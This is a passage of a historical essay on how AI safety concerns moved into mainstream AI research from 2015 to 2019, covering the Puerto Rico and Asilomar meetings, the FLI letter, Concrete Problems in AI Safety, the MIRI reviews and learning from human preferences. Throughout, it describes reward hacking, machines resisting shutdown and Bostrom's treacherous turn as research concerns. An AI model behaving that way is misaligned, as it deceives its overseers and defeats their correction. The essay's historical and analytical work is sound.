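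Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and the panelists included Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge. Selman was appearing alongside Yudkowsky six years after co-chairing a panel that doubted there would be an intelligence explosion and had no member from Yudkowsky's institute. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk was addressing an AI ethics conference, since such events had long belonged to "obscure academics".

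Some of the loudest critics seem to have missed the conference. FLI's caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people, including Poggio, who had been doubtful about image captions, but not LeCun, Ng or Etzioni. Bengio and Hinton aren't named either, and the programme lists none of the five. Someone missing from the photograph could still have attended, but the conference clearly did more to introduce the advocates to AI's senior figures in general than to the leaders of deep learning.

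### What had changed since 2009

Selman's talk is the best record of how AI researchers' views had changed. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, begin with the AAAI panel. He recalled that its members had wanted careful study but felt no great urgency, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later he saw a change in sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

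His main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years researchers had written programs that planned, searched and reasoned on the assumption that another system would tell the program what was in front of it, but none could. Even Stanley, the robot car that Thrun's team raced in 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. A household robot might have been able to plan how to fetch a cup but not to find one. Once a network could pick out the cup, decades of earlier work on planning and reasoning became more useful too. Selman expected that combining perception, learning, inference and planning would be a "game changer".

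He also argued that the way the advance had happened should lower confidence in the field's forecasts, reassuring or not. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Nobody had predicted this, he noted, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

Selman's list of reasons included no arguments by Bostrom or MIRI. By his account, working machines had shifted opinion before the conference. He didn't say how many researchers had changed their minds, and the change was mainly in how much they expected AI to achieve. Later that month he told Popular Science that systems might reach human level in some respects, such as speech and vision, in 10 or 20 years, but that there might be "fundamental barriers" to a computer becoming a great programmer or mathematician. He compared research on runaway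 AI to a physicist calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm, and saw nothing to guard against until somebody showed that it was possible.

Selman reported no consensus on what to do. In 1975 the biologists could point to experiments that endangered the people doing them, and physical containment reduced the danger a good deal. AI had no equivalent. He thought researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed, or autonomous control, which driverless cars needed. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on behavior or a separate module that monitors the main program as it runs. On one slide he called this "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside it. Yudkowsky's institute had used the phrase "Friendly AI" since 2000, but this audience was probably more receptive to it coming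 from Russell.

### A letter that both sides could sign

FLI released an open letter a few days after the conference. On 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories, including the president of AAAI and DeepMind's founders alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni also signed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is only four paragraphs long. The signatories noted a consensus that AI was progressing steadily, said its potential benefits were huge, and asked for research on how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They called for more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not specify the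 pitfalls or mention superintelligence, extinction or the loss of human control, and they gave no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive.

Almost anyone could agree with that wording. An engineer could take it to mean a car that brakes when it should, while Yudkowsky could take it to mean the whole alignment problem. Etzioni had particular reason to like it, since he and Dan Weld of the University of Washington had argued in the 1990s that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". He could sign in 2015 without retracting his criticism of the dystopian vision he disliked. The advocates conceded more in the wording, but for the first time the field's leading researchers had signed a call for safety research.

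AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter. According to the editor's note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, including many AAAI Fellows. In the magazine's list of the earliest signatories, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman are the first four, Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th. The editor says the list follows the order of signing, but somebody probably arranged it, because the names are neatly grouped by profession.

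People involved in the letter described its purpose differently from how many advocates would have. Selman told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's learning system that breaks privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI said the organisers wanted to show that AI researchers were "responsible people". The magazine took Musk's gift, announced within days, as a sign that FLI had more urgent plans than the letter indicated.

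### The research priorities behind the letter

The letter came with a longer document of the same name, whose later version is Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. Two members of FLI had contributed heavily to the first draft, and Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman commented on it, as did Muehlhauser of MIRI. It is far more explicit than the letter. It has a short-term part, which also covers jobs, law and weapons, and a long-term part, and the same four engineering problems appear in both:

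| Problem | In the short term | In the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: "Did I build the system right?" | prove that a driverless car's software meets its specification | prove something about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity: "Did I build the right system?" | write a goal for a robot vacuum cleaner that it cannot satisfy in a silly way | learn what people value, which nobody can write down in full |
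| Security | keep attackers out | build a "container" for a system that might misbehave |
| Control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | hand a car back to its driver safely | build a capable system that lets people switch it off |

The vacuum cleaner shows why a proof is not enough. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container, the best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. A mathematician could prove that the robot carries out its goal perfectly, but not that the goal was a good one, because "good" has no separate formal definition to check it against. A proof also depends on assumptions about the robot's surroundings, and these may be false.

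Arranging the problems this way made the advocates' worries look like harder cases of ordinary engineering. A researcher who cared about driverless cars and one who cared about superintelligence could work under the same heading. The arrangement also hid a disagreement, because Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only until it is powerful enough to stop, can't happen in a machine as simple as a vacuum cleaner.

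For the long-term part, Russell and colleagues needed an argument that did not depend on anyone's forecast. They wrote that the chance of building broadly human-like AI in the foreseeable future "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. But insurance is worth buying only if it covers the loss, and Ng had doubted that early safety research could help at all. The list of projects answers him better, since he could judge whether he would know how to start each one. One of them was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. Ng and Russell had written a paper on the method in 2000.

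The document also describes Omohundro's argument that a system pursuing a task would rationally avoid shutdown, and calls for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not. It recommends studying resource acquisition and cites MIRI's papers on logic. In the last part, on the intelligence explosion, Russell and his co-authors present other people's views instead of their own, first those of the AAAI panel, including its "overall skepticism", and then those of a Stanford project that listed loss of control as a subject for study. By the time *AI Magazine* published the document, critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description Russell and his co-authors "vigorously" contested.

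David Krueger made the opposite complaint in emails to the Montreal deep learning group, arguing that the priorities document failed to convey how urgent the problem was. He guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support. He thought the long list of open questions showed that people understood almost nothing about the risks, so a call for somewhat more research was far too weak.

Krueger was probably right about the motive. Selman and Krakovna both said they wanted to reassure people, and a letter about extinction would surely have lost some of the signatures that made this one valuable. It is harder to say whether the compromise was a mistake. With a blunter letter, fewer researchers might have read the section on off switches in the attachment. But researchers could also sign the four-paragraph letter without opening the attachment, and FLI could not know how many did.

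### "Even if we judge the risks to be very small"

Dietterich and Horvitz, the second and third names on the letter, published their own view twice in 2015. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) appeared on a computing blog on 26 January, during AAAI's winter meeting in Texas. They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact. In October they published a revised article, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in a leading computing magazine. They replaced the line about science fiction with a statement that computer scientists must keep investigating the possible loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be very small and far off.

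They still doubted an intelligence explosion, and still thought the nearer problems more important. They now sorted those into five classes:

- Bugs. AI software has programming errors like any other, and a system that learned its behavior may also meet situations its designers never imagined. They suggested a monitoring layer that compares the system's actions with the designer's intentions.
- Cyberattacks. An enemy who tampers with a system's training data can change how it behaves.
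- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A passenger tells a driverless car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
- Shared autonomy. Some airline accidents happened when pilots took over from the autopilot without understanding the situation.
- Socioeconomic effects. Automation may partly explain why typical wages had fallen behind economic output per person.

The two camps came closest on the third class. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many of the stories about superintelligence were variations on it, because in each one people had failed to tell a machine properly what to do. Russell explained the danger in nearly the same way, but Dietterich and Horvitz proposed a different remedy. They argued that a good system must work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally, and must determine when to stop and ask.

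An advocate could object that working out what a passenger really wants takes common sense, which Selman's slides had listed among the unsolved problems. Bostrom would add that a machine, like his paperclip maker, can understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it. Dietterich and Horvitz did not reply to that here, but they did ask for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control".

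Between the two versions, Dietterich and Horvitz changed how they spoke to colleagues about the remote risk. In January they mostly dismissed it, but by October they were telling computer scientists that they had a duty to look into it. The change was smaller than a conversion, because both men had signed FLI's letter before the first version appeared, and in 2009 Horvitz's own panel had wanted research on unexpected behavior in complex systems. By July 2015 Dietterich also had a grant from FLI.

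### The argument at NIPS

In December 2015 NIPS, deep learning's own conference, took up the subject in a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us", whose speakers included both LeCun and Ng. The fullest account is Conn's, written for FLI. LeCun said he did not want to discuss human-level intelligence "because I don't know what that means really". He argued that even human intelligence is less general than people like to think, and added curiosity to the instincts he saw no reason to build into a machine. Ng, who had earlier compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, now compared them to worrying about difficulties in travelling to Alpha Centauri.

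Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He found some of the public talk silly, but he expected advanced AI to change society profoundly, for better or worse, and wanted to start on the technical, legal and social questions early. Marcus did not want to wait for human-level AI before worrying, because "better AI" was already causing security problems.

Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start safety work and hardly at all about whether to do it. That roughly describes LeCun's view but overstates Ng's support for the work. Ng doubted that anyone could do anything useful yet and merely tolerated those who tried. Conn also claimed at the start of the article that researchers' lack of worry "changed quickly" during 2015, but conceded near the end that many still weren't worried.

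She also reports that the panelists all expected AI to improve incrementally, with no single dramatic event. If so, they rejected the fast takeoff in Bostrom's book, and with it much of his reason for thinking that people would have only one chance to get the goal right. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard said that, for now, people who dislike what a system does can reprogram it, but the advocates' case was about future systems that people could no longer reprogram.

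When the subject turned to jobs, the participants divided differently. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun answered that the world had got through the steam engine, and Ng and Brynjolfsson replied that technology now changed much faster. Bostrom was optimistic, pointing out that aristocrats, children and retired people have generally managed to enjoy not working. So being skeptical about superintelligence did not mean being complacent about AI in general.

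### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents it as the next step after Puerto Rico, with even more AI researchers. FLI's published schedule lists Bengio, who two years earlier had been sending his students an article against FLI's letter, as the second speaker on the first morning.

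This time the organisers wanted a statement of principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they produced one. The institute's staff listed the opinions they found in existing reports on AI and condensed the list. They surveyed the guests before the conference and rewrote the draft. At Asilomar, small groups argued over each principle, added new ones and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one. Everyone then voted on every version, and the institute kept only the 23 that had at least 90 per cent support. One signatory told the institute that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier lists from Stanford, the White House and others.

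A 90 per cent rule favours sentences that nobody minds. In a room of 100 people, eleven objectors are enough to remove a principle, so anything that the skeptics really disliked had little chance, and neither did anything that the committed advocates found dangerously weak. What survived is in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Eighteen of the principles concern research and ethics, for example that judges should be able to get an explanation from any AI used in a courtroom. The last five come under "Longer-term Issues":

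- Principle 19: since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities.
- Principle 20: advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves matching care and resources.
- Principle 21: planning for risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", should match their expected impact.
- Principle 22: systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need strict safety and control measures.
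- Principle 23: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

The Asilomar principles of 2017 explicitly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk, which the 2015 letter had avoided. Nine in ten of a mixed group of researchers, lawyers and economists accepted the wording, although FLI had chosen whom to invite.

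The principles committed people to much less than their wording suggests. Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce AI risks in proportion to their expected impact, so someone who gives an AI catastrophe a one-in-ten chance has to support an enormous effort, while someone who gives it one in a billion can support very little. Principle 22 applies only if somebody builds a self-improving system, so a researcher who thinks this is impossible can agree to it without expecting to have to do anything.

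The signatories' comments, published by the Future of Life Institute, show that agreeing on principle 19 did not settle their disagreement. Weld agreed with it because a scientist shouldn't make unjustified assumptions, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He called that idea a distraction from job losses and from terrorists with AI. Yampolskiy took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for that. Bengio commented on shared prosperity instead, and said that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

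Scott Alexander, who was on the advocates' side but didn't work for FLI, attended as a guest. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he called most of the principles "generic platitudes". The guests discussed the wording over lunch. A Harvard professor calmly led Alexander's table to what seemed the obvious answers, but some guests elsewhere rolled their eyes, and Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The guests may have fought over such general principles because they suspected that small changes in wording would matter later.

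Alexander also thought the conference had worked very well as what he described as a coming-out party for AI safety research. The afternoon on superintelligence was placed between safer subjects, such as drones and biased algorithms, so researchers could tell their friends that they had come for those. FLI had arranged the Puerto Rico programme in much the same way. One popular talk at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo", and included the story of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then found that the professor was secretly working on it too. The story is second-hand and anonymous, but if many researchers were in that position, seeing respected colleagues applaud at a meeting could be enough to change what they did without changing what they believed. Alexander joked that the event made everyone know that everyone valued alignment research,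 "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

There is fairly good evidence that the meetings made the subject respectable, but very little evidence that they changed anyone's mind. Selman said the mood had changed before the Puerto Rico meeting and credited advances in computer vision. LeCun and Ng signed or tolerated what FLI produced and kept saying what they had said in 2014. Bengio had changed his view, but he had also spent those years arguing with his own student, and nobody can separate the influence of those arguments from that of the meetings.

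The most concrete agreement Alexander describes, from the technical discussions, was that several problems become easier if a machine treats its rewards as clues to what people want, never being sure it has understood them. Suppose a robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that finishing a job is worth 10 points to its owner, and a 30 per cent chance that it does 20 points of harm. If the robot disables its off switch and carries on, the expected result is 7 − 6 = 1 point. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case is true and stops the robot only when the job would do harm, the expected result is 7 points. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, the reverse of what Omohundro predicted for a robot certain of its goal. The advantage shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes, and it disappears once the robot is sure that the job is good.

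The researchers at Asilomar thought this was technically possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. Alexander saw this as an example of Bostrom's long-standing point that a good idea about safety has to arrive early enough for the field to build on it. A skeptic could test the idea on a small robot without accepting Bostrom's point.

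## 2016 to 2019: turning the worry into machine learning research

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

By 2016 AI researchers could admit to an interest in safety, but they had little to start from if they wanted to run experiments on it. On 22 June, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed problems and suggested experiments for each. Its main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

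Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu, Ng's company, before he joined Google's deep learning group, so nobody could dismiss him as a "good old-fashioned AI" researcher. He explained his motives on a podcast that August (transcribed in Conn, 2016). He had noticed that speech recognisers that nearly matched people on clear American speech performed terribly on other accents or with background noise. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found their work "quite thought provoking", but thought researchers should stick, for now, to the kinds of system that people were already building.

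Amodei and colleagues wrote about "accidents", meaning harm that nobody intended and that follows from poor design. They sorted accidents by the designer's mistake. A designer may choose the wrong objective, may have the right one but be unable to check it often enough, or may train the system on too little data or the wrong data. Most of their five problems resemble something the risk advocates had already described:

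| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Closest older concern |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Russell's warning that a system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out |
| Reward hacking | close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Bostrom's machine that paralyses faces into smiles |
| Scalable oversight | throw away somebody's phone, because it cannot ask about every object | nobody can write down human values in full |
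| Safe exploration | push a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens | some mistakes are impossible to undo |
| Distributional shift | clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory | good behavior in tests may not last |

The vase example extends the argument between LeCun and the advocates about missing penalties. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but an office also contains sockets, walls and many other things a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for one penalty to cover everything. The simplest one subtracts points for any difference between the office now and at the start. But the robot then has a reason to stop people from moving their chairs, because it loses points for their changes too. A better penalty compares the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing"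 is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed penalizing a robot for having influence, whether or not the robot uses it. Of the paper's ideas, this was the closest to Omohundro's worry about machines that gather resources. One existing measure of influence counts, in bits, how precisely an agent can control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase immediately to remove its own power to break the vase later. None of these ideas solved the problem, but a graduate student could test them in simulation.

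There were already real cases of reward hacking. An evolutionary program meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Game-playing agents had won video games by exploiting glitches. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system to see whether it exploits them. They added that a sufficiently capable agent might notice the trip wire and avoid it while still causing harm in less obvious ways. This is very close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, though they gave it one sentence and didn't use his term.

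Safe exploration and distributional shift owed less to the advocates. Engineers had long programmed robot helicopters to climb whenever they came too close to the ground, which works as long as the designers know every danger in advance. The robot with the harsh chemicals has no experience of offices and, unlike Bostrom's machine, is not hiding anything. One proposed experiment was to build a speech recogniser that could detect when an unfamiliar accent had made its transcription unreliable.

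Amodei and colleagues left out extinction and the intelligence explosion. They brought up superintelligent agents mainly to say that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "futurist community" and called MIRI's work more philosophical than their own. But Christiano, one of the six co-authors, had taken part in MIRI's first workshop, and an FLI grant from Musk's programme supported his work on the list. Amodei also told the podcast that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans are "how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing".

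### What the skeptics accepted

Olah (2016) announced the list on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". MIT Technology Review described this as an attempt by Google to find "a middle way", at a time when some experts thought talk of superintelligence was harming the field.

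Even Etzioni told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought skeptics like Etzioni had mostly objected that the problem was too vague to work on. He said he had met nobody who thought researchers should ignore unintended behavior altogether. Amodei was describing the reception of his own work, but Etzioni's praise is good evidence that he was at least partly right.

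Etzioni had not changed his mind about superintelligence. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post, quotes him telling an audience that the case for worrying about it was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. So skeptics could approve of the research without sharing the belief that had led some people to it.

A later criticism was that the list did not fit present-day accidents well enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for what such technical frameworks miss. The cleaning robot example involves one designer and one office, but if a company sells a faulty system to a hospital, the harm may also depend on who bought it and who was supposed to check it.

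### MIRI's mathematics and its reviewers

MIRI still spent most of its effort on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, in a programme called Agent Foundations. One of its subjects was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. A machine with no time to calculate a distant digit of pi should presumably give each possible value a 10 per cent chance, although the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory is little help here, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

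Another subject was how a system should reason about computations like its own. This matters in decision theory when two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate. Each copy can infer that the other will make the same choice, so it seems wrong for either to treat the other's choice as independent of its own. MIRI wanted to understand such questions in principle before anyone built a very powerful reasoner.

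In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, and first organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its recent results for reviewers to assess. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, reviewed the work, but only two people close to Open Philanthropy assessed the fifth result, which MIRI kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

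Open Philanthropy said the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on proof-checking software. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student could produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

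The four advisers, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt, had just published a competing agenda, so MIRI could reasonably have asked for judges with less at stake. The outside academics had no such stake, but they were mostly unimpressed too. Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It thought its judgement might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess the work, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. It also thought that MIRI's "undiplomatic" way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. Only one member of MIRI's staff, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

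MIRI (2016) admitted that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. It answered that two of the papers had led directly to a much stronger result, logical induction, which the outside academics had not seen. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI wrote that if reviewers had missed the importance of the earlier papers, its explanations might have been weak. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) thanked the reviewers for "a very valuable record".

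Before the review, MIRI had predicted that readers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would need much longer conversations to see the point. This may well be true of unfamiliar research, but a group with poor results might say the same, and the explanation left donors with little evidence except MIRI's own opinion of its work. The following year, Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount.

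MIRI moved some way toward machine learning. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* starts from the possibility that future general AI will have much in common with existing learning systems. In the summer of 2016, MIRI held a colloquium series in Berkeley, timed to end just before ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The first week was about why people find it hard to see how an AI system reached its answer.

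### Workshops and laboratory teams

The day after Google announced the list of five problems, Steinhardt and others held a safety workshop at ICML in New York called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the call for papers, asked how a system can recognise bad inputs, adapt to a changed environment and let people monitor it well enough to intervene. It gave driverless cars and automated surgical assistants as examples and did not mention superintelligence. The organisers included Dietterich and two researchers from MIRI, so the workshop brought together people who disagreed about the intelligence explosion.

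A second workshop, with 29 papers, followed at NIPS in December. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored it and hoped such events would "embed safety in the wider field". NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes the aim as strengthening "reliability engineering for machine learning systems". An engineer could attend without learning that a group worried about human extinction had helped pay for it. ICML held another workshop in the series in 2017.

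Safety researchers also found jobs at companies and laboratories trying to build general AI. Amodei moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016, planning to test the five problems on real systems, and Christiano joined him there. Legg worked on safety at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, laboratories like DeepMind offered more resources, time and prestige for such work than universities did. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the magazine that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use.

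### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

The two laboratories soon published a joint paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train an agent for tasks that people can recognise as done well but cannot easily define, such as scrambling an egg. They cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger that a system's objective may not match human values. They also wrote that solving the problem would make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks, which appealed to researchers with no interest in superintelligence.

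Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program selects pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says that they cannot compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behavior in a way that predicts these choices.
4. The agent learns to earn high scores from the reward model, which produces new behavior for the person to compare.

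If the reward model gives the first clip a total score of A and the second B, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. When the person picks the clip with the lower score, training adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since even careful people make mistakes.

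The researchers hired contractors with no special expertise, gave them a description of one or two sentences and asked them to compare hundreds or thousands of clips. The agents learned most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they were tried on with between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, and the contractors saw less than one per cent of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about an hour of feedback, although nobody knew how to write a reward for that by hand.

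This was a practical answer to the problem of scalable oversight, and it gave the debate about goals an experiment that other laboratories could repeat, which it had lacked in 2014. Christiano and colleagues also found that they had to keep collecting human judgements during training, partly because the agent would otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so advocates could now point to reward hacking in a working system. But the method rewards whatever looks good to a person in a short clip. People who can judge a backflip this way may not be able to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Companies later used versions of the method to train chatbots, so research that began partly as a safety project also helped make AI more useful and more profitable.

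### Was it a mistake to speak the field's language?

The new approach also attracted people. Amodei said in August 2016 that both new and established researchers had been telling him they wanted to work on safety, and that there had been too few a year earlier. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, later rose about twentyfold in three years. Much of that growth must be due to the success of chatbots, and nobody can say how much of it depended on the 2016 list of problems.

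Krueger, who had commented on a draft of the list, remembers less enthusiasm. He thinks the list and the first workshops gave the topic some legitimacy, but he felt that the polite strangers he met at conferences were changing the subject, as people do with a member of a cult. His colleagues' indifference is not surprising, because ordinary technical problems had let researchers work on AI safety without thinking about extinction.

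Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the attempt to persuade machine learning researchers did real damage. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that the two groups had different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts. Machine learning researchers gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function. The simple idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language did not fit their ontology, and neither did situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Large language models have since made both ideas familiar, and Ngo takes this as a sign that the advocates' concepts were better.

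Ngo thinks safety researchers wasted time on objections they found nitpicky and sometimes confused themselves. His example is "goal misgeneralization", a term for a system that learns the wrong goal from its training and pursues it in new situations. The term implies that there was one correct way to generalise from the training, but Ngo thinks nobody has defined what that is. He applies the same criticism to his own work and to MIRI's attempt to formalise instrumental convergence. He says Open Philanthropy and others, himself included, made "a significant mistake" by pushing hard for engagement with machine learning. He thinks new ideas should have had more time to develop before mainstream researchers attacked them.

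Ngo concedes that those researchers were good at making safety researchers more precise and at connecting their work to earlier literature, and that some ideas may have benefited from being put in machine learning terms. Some commenters on his post defended the more conventional work. One argued that if powerful AI is close, making current models behave well matters more than new concepts. Another objected that researchers could not stop all experiments on honesty while they waited for a scientific theory of it.

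Ngo is probably right that some of the advocates' concepts described later systems better than the machine learning concepts of 2016 did, but that doesn't mean the advocates should have developed them alone. Situational awareness became convincing once people could test models for it, and many of the people who knew how to run those tests had come from machine learning. The preferences research also complicates his argument. It expressed a goal as a reward function, as he complains, but the same technique later helped train models that follow instructions in ordinary language.

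Jacob Steinhardt had helped write the list of five problems, run the workshops and review MIRI. In *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts, he took a middle position. He contrasted an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems and uses thought experiments like Bostrom's paperclip maker. He thought machine learning researchers underrated the philosophical approach, because larger systems can develop abilities and faults that smaller ones do not have, but he also thought experimental findings often apply surprisingly well to later systems. If he is right on both points, Amodei's experiments were worth doing but could not have revealed every problem in advance.

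### Research outside peer review

Transformer reports nearly the opposite problem to the one Ngo complained of: safety researchers still publish much of their work outside journals and conferences, often on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Some think human-level AI is too close to wait for reviewers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023 Krueger listed other reasons researchers had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy.

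Natural language processing researchers complained that newcomers from the safety community kept reinventing existing methods for looking inside models because they paid little attention to academic work. Other critics compared research on AI "scheming" with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it. A small group of friends who share a belief about AI may make the same mistake, and outside reviewers are more likely to notice it.

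Peer review would not solve all of this. Researchers across machine learning now post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to chatbots. The safety community differs mainly in who reads and funds its work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of the magazine Transformer, which discloses this.

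Ngo and Transformer can both be partly right, since safety researchers borrowed machine learning's concepts without always exposing their work to the field's criticism. Safety researchers inside AI companies face another kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything that might look bad, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than whether the research was sound.

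## Surveys of what researchers believe

Risk advocates and skeptics both claimed that the experts agreed with them. Alexander's list showed that some researchers were worried, and Kruel's letters had reached only 37 people, so in 2014 nobody could say what most AI researchers thought about the risk.

In a poll published in 1973, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that about half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

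### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

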